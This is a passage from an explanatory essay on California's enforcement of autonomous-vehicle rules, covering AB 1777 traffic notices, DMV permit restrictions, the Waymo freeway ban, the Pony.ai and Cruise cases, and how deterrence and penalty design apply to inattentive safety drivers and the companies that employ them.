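6. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement that Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, quotes.

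The California Assembly Transportation Committee says this began on 1 January 2026, but the DMV's rules give the correct date, 1 July. The underlying law, AB 1777, sets no date for the notices and delays them until the DMV issues regulations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024).

How many notices police have issued since then is unclear. Even the DMV may lack a full count, because it relies on the company to forward the notice after a traffic stop. A company that fails to forward one risks its permit, but only if the DMV finds out about the notice. Requiring police to send the DMV a copy of every notice would solve this at little cost.

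The notice carries no set fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Land Line reports that critics of AB 1777 complained that the law did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice. According to the office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the law, the notices were meant to give the DMV enough data to track safety and adjust permits.

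Koopman largely accepts this reasoning. He told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is what happens afterwards. In San Francisco, driverless taxis received 589 parking tickets in 2024, with fines of just over $65,000, according to Washington Post figures in SAN's *No driver, no ticket?*. That is about $110 a ticket, which a company can easily treat as a cost of doing business.

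The DMV can't simply count a fleet's notices as it counts a driver's points. If 3,000 cars each committed one violation every two years, the fleet would commit 1,500 a year, or about four a day. It would reach the limit for a human driver within a day, even though each car drove better than many people do. A rate per mile would be fairer, but it would also depend on how many police officers were watching.

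The notice has a more basic weakness as a check on inattentive supervisors, because the car has to break a traffic law first. If a test driver sleeps while the software drives perfectly, there is no traffic violation to report. The Vehicle Code requires test drivers to monitor the car, but AB 1777 defines a notice as covering violations "by an autonomous vehicle", and sleeping is something the driver did. The notice also doesn't have to name the safety driver or remote assistant, so the DMV would have to ask for the name afterwards.

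Tesla's Bay Area service falls outside this system because its cars count as Level 2. If one runs a red light, police can ticket the safety driver. If one of Tesla's driverless cars does the same in Austin, Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. A Tesla employee in California may therefore be fined for an error that would be the company's responsibility in Texas.

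### Restrictions on a permit

Until April 2026, the California DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a company's permit, both of which are hard to justify for a few sleepy drivers. The DMV can now also reduce the company's fleet, exclude areas, roads or weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions speed limits.

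These restrictions could fit supervisors' lapses well. If an audit found that safety drivers dozed off mostly after midnight, the DMV could ban testing at night until the company changed its shifts. If solo drivers kept using their phones, the DMV could require a second person in the car.

The DMV may suspend a company's testing permit without a crash or traffic violation if an act or omission by an employee or contractor leads it to find that the company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. Failing to watch the road could count as an omission. One lapse would be unlikely to establish such a risk, but a high lapse rate in a random sample might.

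The DMV must normally give 15 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit. It must act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. The company may demand a hearing and can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it has fixed the problem.

Waymo provides the most important example so far. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

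Waymo's cars could still use surface streets, where the company probably does most of its business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), it operates more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, so the order probably had a much wider effect than a fine would have.

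But earlier measures had not prevented these incidents. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV said the November incidents happened despite a previous restriction and corrective actions. A complete freeway ban doesn't rely on the company being motivated to improve, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a construction zone there.

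Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This is a reasonable way to collect the evidence the DMV wants, but it replaces a software problem with a human attention problem. The specialists have to notice a closure the software has missed while travelling at nearly 30 metres a second. An order to put drivers back on board should therefore set conditions for their breaks and monitoring.

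### Pony.ai and Cruise

The DMV rarely used its older powers. It acted against only two manufacturers between the start of testing and June 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

The action against Pony.ai is the closest precedent for penalising a company over its supervisors. In May 2022, the DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because Pony.ai had failed to monitor their driving records. The DMV had found numerous violations on those records while reviewing the permit for renewal. The committee's paper mistakenly places the revocation after a reinstatement in late 2022, but it also reports that Pony.ai eventually got a permit back. The company has since moved its operations out of California.

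The DMV set a useful precedent by penalising Pony.ai without waiting for one of these drivers to cause a crash. But the case shows only that the DMV will enforce a duty to check supervisors when the evidence is already in its records and easy to find, and it has no similar records of whether supervisors are paying attention.

The Cruise case shows why the DMV needed milder sanctions than a shutdown. In August 2023, Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could have stopped the service altogether but instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and a dispute arose over video of the incident, the DMV took away the company's driverless permits.

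In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in fines: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a criminal case brought by federal prosecutors and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. All three were for what Cruise had reported or withheld, not for the way the car drove. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more, because it never regained permission to carry passengers without a driver and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service.

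These penalties give companies a strong reason to hand over embarrassing video, but not to record it in the first place.

### Who deserves the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they shield the system and its maker from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

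The idea fits a safety monitor who has only a stop button and whose car is hit from behind, or a driver who gets an alarm a fifth of a second before impact. It fits the Tempe crash less well, because the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Even a bored operator chooses whether to play a television show when their job is to watch the road.

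A regulator can penalise the company as well as the supervisor, because both had a duty. Uber could reasonably have expected some operators to use their phones, since it had already caught 18 of them doing so. Penalising only the operator who looked away would not address the manager's failure to check the footage.

The right penalty depends on what the supervisor chose and what the company could have prevented:

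| What happened | Supervisor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver watches a video | Dismissal or a fine, and possibly charges if somebody is hurt | Penalty if it rarely checked its drivers |
| A safety driver falls asleep in the tenth hour of a night shift | No penalty if the driver had reported being tired | Penalty for the schedule |
| A safety driver watches the road but trusts the car for two seconds too long | Retraining | Penalty if it told drivers to hold back |
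| A remote assistant misses a school bus's stop arm | Retraining, unless the assistant wasn't looking at the screen | Penalty if it never tested the assistant on school buses |
| A safety monitor has no way to prevent a crash | None | Responsible for the design of the job |

Koopman would put more responsibility on manufacturers. He and the law professor William Widen have proposed that courts treat the automation as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human, and hold the manufacturer liable when it drives negligently. Victims would not have to prove which line of code was defective. The proposal works well for a car with nobody on board. With a safety driver, a court would still have to decide how much of the fault was the person's, and a company could argue that its software drove badly only because it relied on the driver to step in.

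Manufacturers tend to accept responsibility only when their software is officially the driver. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Tesla, by contrast, says users of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) must actively monitor it. The industry's association praised California's new rules as a workable path but did not specifically address the ticketing provisions, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

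A ride-hailing driver who uses Level 2 assistance in his own car has no employer to share the blame, so he pays the traffic fine himself. The ride-hailing company could suspend him from its app and the carmaker could lock him out of the software, but they would first have to know what he was doing.

### Do penalties change behaviour?

A simple way to estimate how much a fine should deter is to multiply it by the chance of having to pay it:

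expected fine = chance of detection × fine

If a regulator catches 1% of lapses and fines the company $10,000 for each, the expected fine is $100 per lapse. The company could reduce this cost by paying for breaks and for people to review video. Suppose its drivers have 200 lapses a day between them, and a programme that costs $2,000 a day would halve that number. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the incentive disappears:

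| Chance of detection | Expected fine per lapse | Saved per day by halving lapses | Fine needed to make the programme pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.01% | $1 | $100 | $200,000 |

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence on crime and concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. A regulator that catches a hundredth as many lapses is therefore unlikely to compensate fully by making the fine a hundred times larger, even though it could in theory.

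This should apply strongly to safety drivers, since each time they look at a phone without consequences, they learn that it is safe to look again. Even a 1% chance of detection per glance would be strict by present standards. Vasquez, whom Uber never reprimanded, looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. At 1% per glance, she would have had about a one in five chance of being caught in that time.

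When New York banned drivers from holding phones in 2001, the share who did so fell from 2.3% to 1.1%, according to a 2004 study by McCartt and Geary. About a year later it was back at 2.1%. The law was still in force, but drivers had presumably learned that they would usually go unpunished.

Police in Hartford, Connecticut, and Syracuse, New York, ran several well-publicised campaigns against phone use. The share of drivers holding a phone dropped from 6.6% to 2.9% in Hartford and from 3.7% to 2.5% in Syracuse. This suggests that drivers put their phones down when they expect police to be looking, though other influences may explain some of the drop. The effect on crashes is less certain. In 2010, the Highway Loss Data Institute found no reduction in insurance claims after four states banned texting at the wheel.

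An employer could detect lapses far more reliably than the police can, because it has a camera in the car for the whole shift. If it reviews each driver's footage every week and talks to anyone who used a phone, it may not need a severe punishment.

Penalties can only deter what people decide to do, such as using a phone, and drivers can't decide never to daydream. Companies can respond to involuntary lapses by changing the job, which is another reason to penalise companies.

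Restrictions on a permit are harder for a company to absorb than fines. If the DMV halved a fleet of 1,000 cars that each bring in $250 a day, the company would lose $125,000 in revenue every day, equivalent to a $10,000 fine roughly every two hours. It could end the loss by fixing the problem, so it would have a reason to do so quickly.

### Penalising a company that does not check

A regulator can penalise a company for each lapse or for having no proper system to prevent and detect lapses. Fining only proven lapses can discourage companies from monitoring their drivers. At $10,000 per lapse, a company that films its drivers and reviews the footage may find 50 lapses a month and pay $500,000 in fines, while a company without cameras finds none and pays nothing.

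A missing programme is also much easier to detect than a lapse. An inspector who visits once a year and asks for the camera footage, review records and shift schedule would almost certainly notice if they did not exist. If the chance of detection is 95%, a $10,000 fine has an expected cost of $9,500, compared with $100 if the same fine applies to a lapse with a 1% chance of detection.

But a company's programme can exist mainly on paper, as Uber's did. The rule should therefore specify how much footage the company must review and require it to measure its lapse rate, which the regulator can compare with the rate in its own random sample.

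A robotaxi regulator could encourage honesty by waiving the fine for a lapse that a company finds, reports and corrects. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to a confidential federal programme within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The robotaxi regulator should still penalise a company that keeps reporting the same lapse without changing anything, or whose reported rate of lapses is far below the rate in the regulator's sample.

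For example, a regulator could use these steps:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The company reports a lapse and corrects the cause | No fine |
| The company does not review footage or test its remote assistants | Fine for each week without checks |
| The regulator's sample shows a high lapse rate | Shorter shifts or a second person in the car |
| The lapse rate stays high | Smaller fleet or fewer operating hours |
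| The company deletes or withholds evidence | Suspension of the permit |

California already has most of the powers needed for the last three rows, at least over companies that need its permits, and it can suspend a testing permit if a company ignores a request for information. But it has no rule requiring companies to check their supervisors' attention. Senate Bill 1246, introduced by Senator Dave Cortese, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor at a time. A regulator could prove a breach from staffing records, but a company could comply without checking whether its operators gave the right answers.
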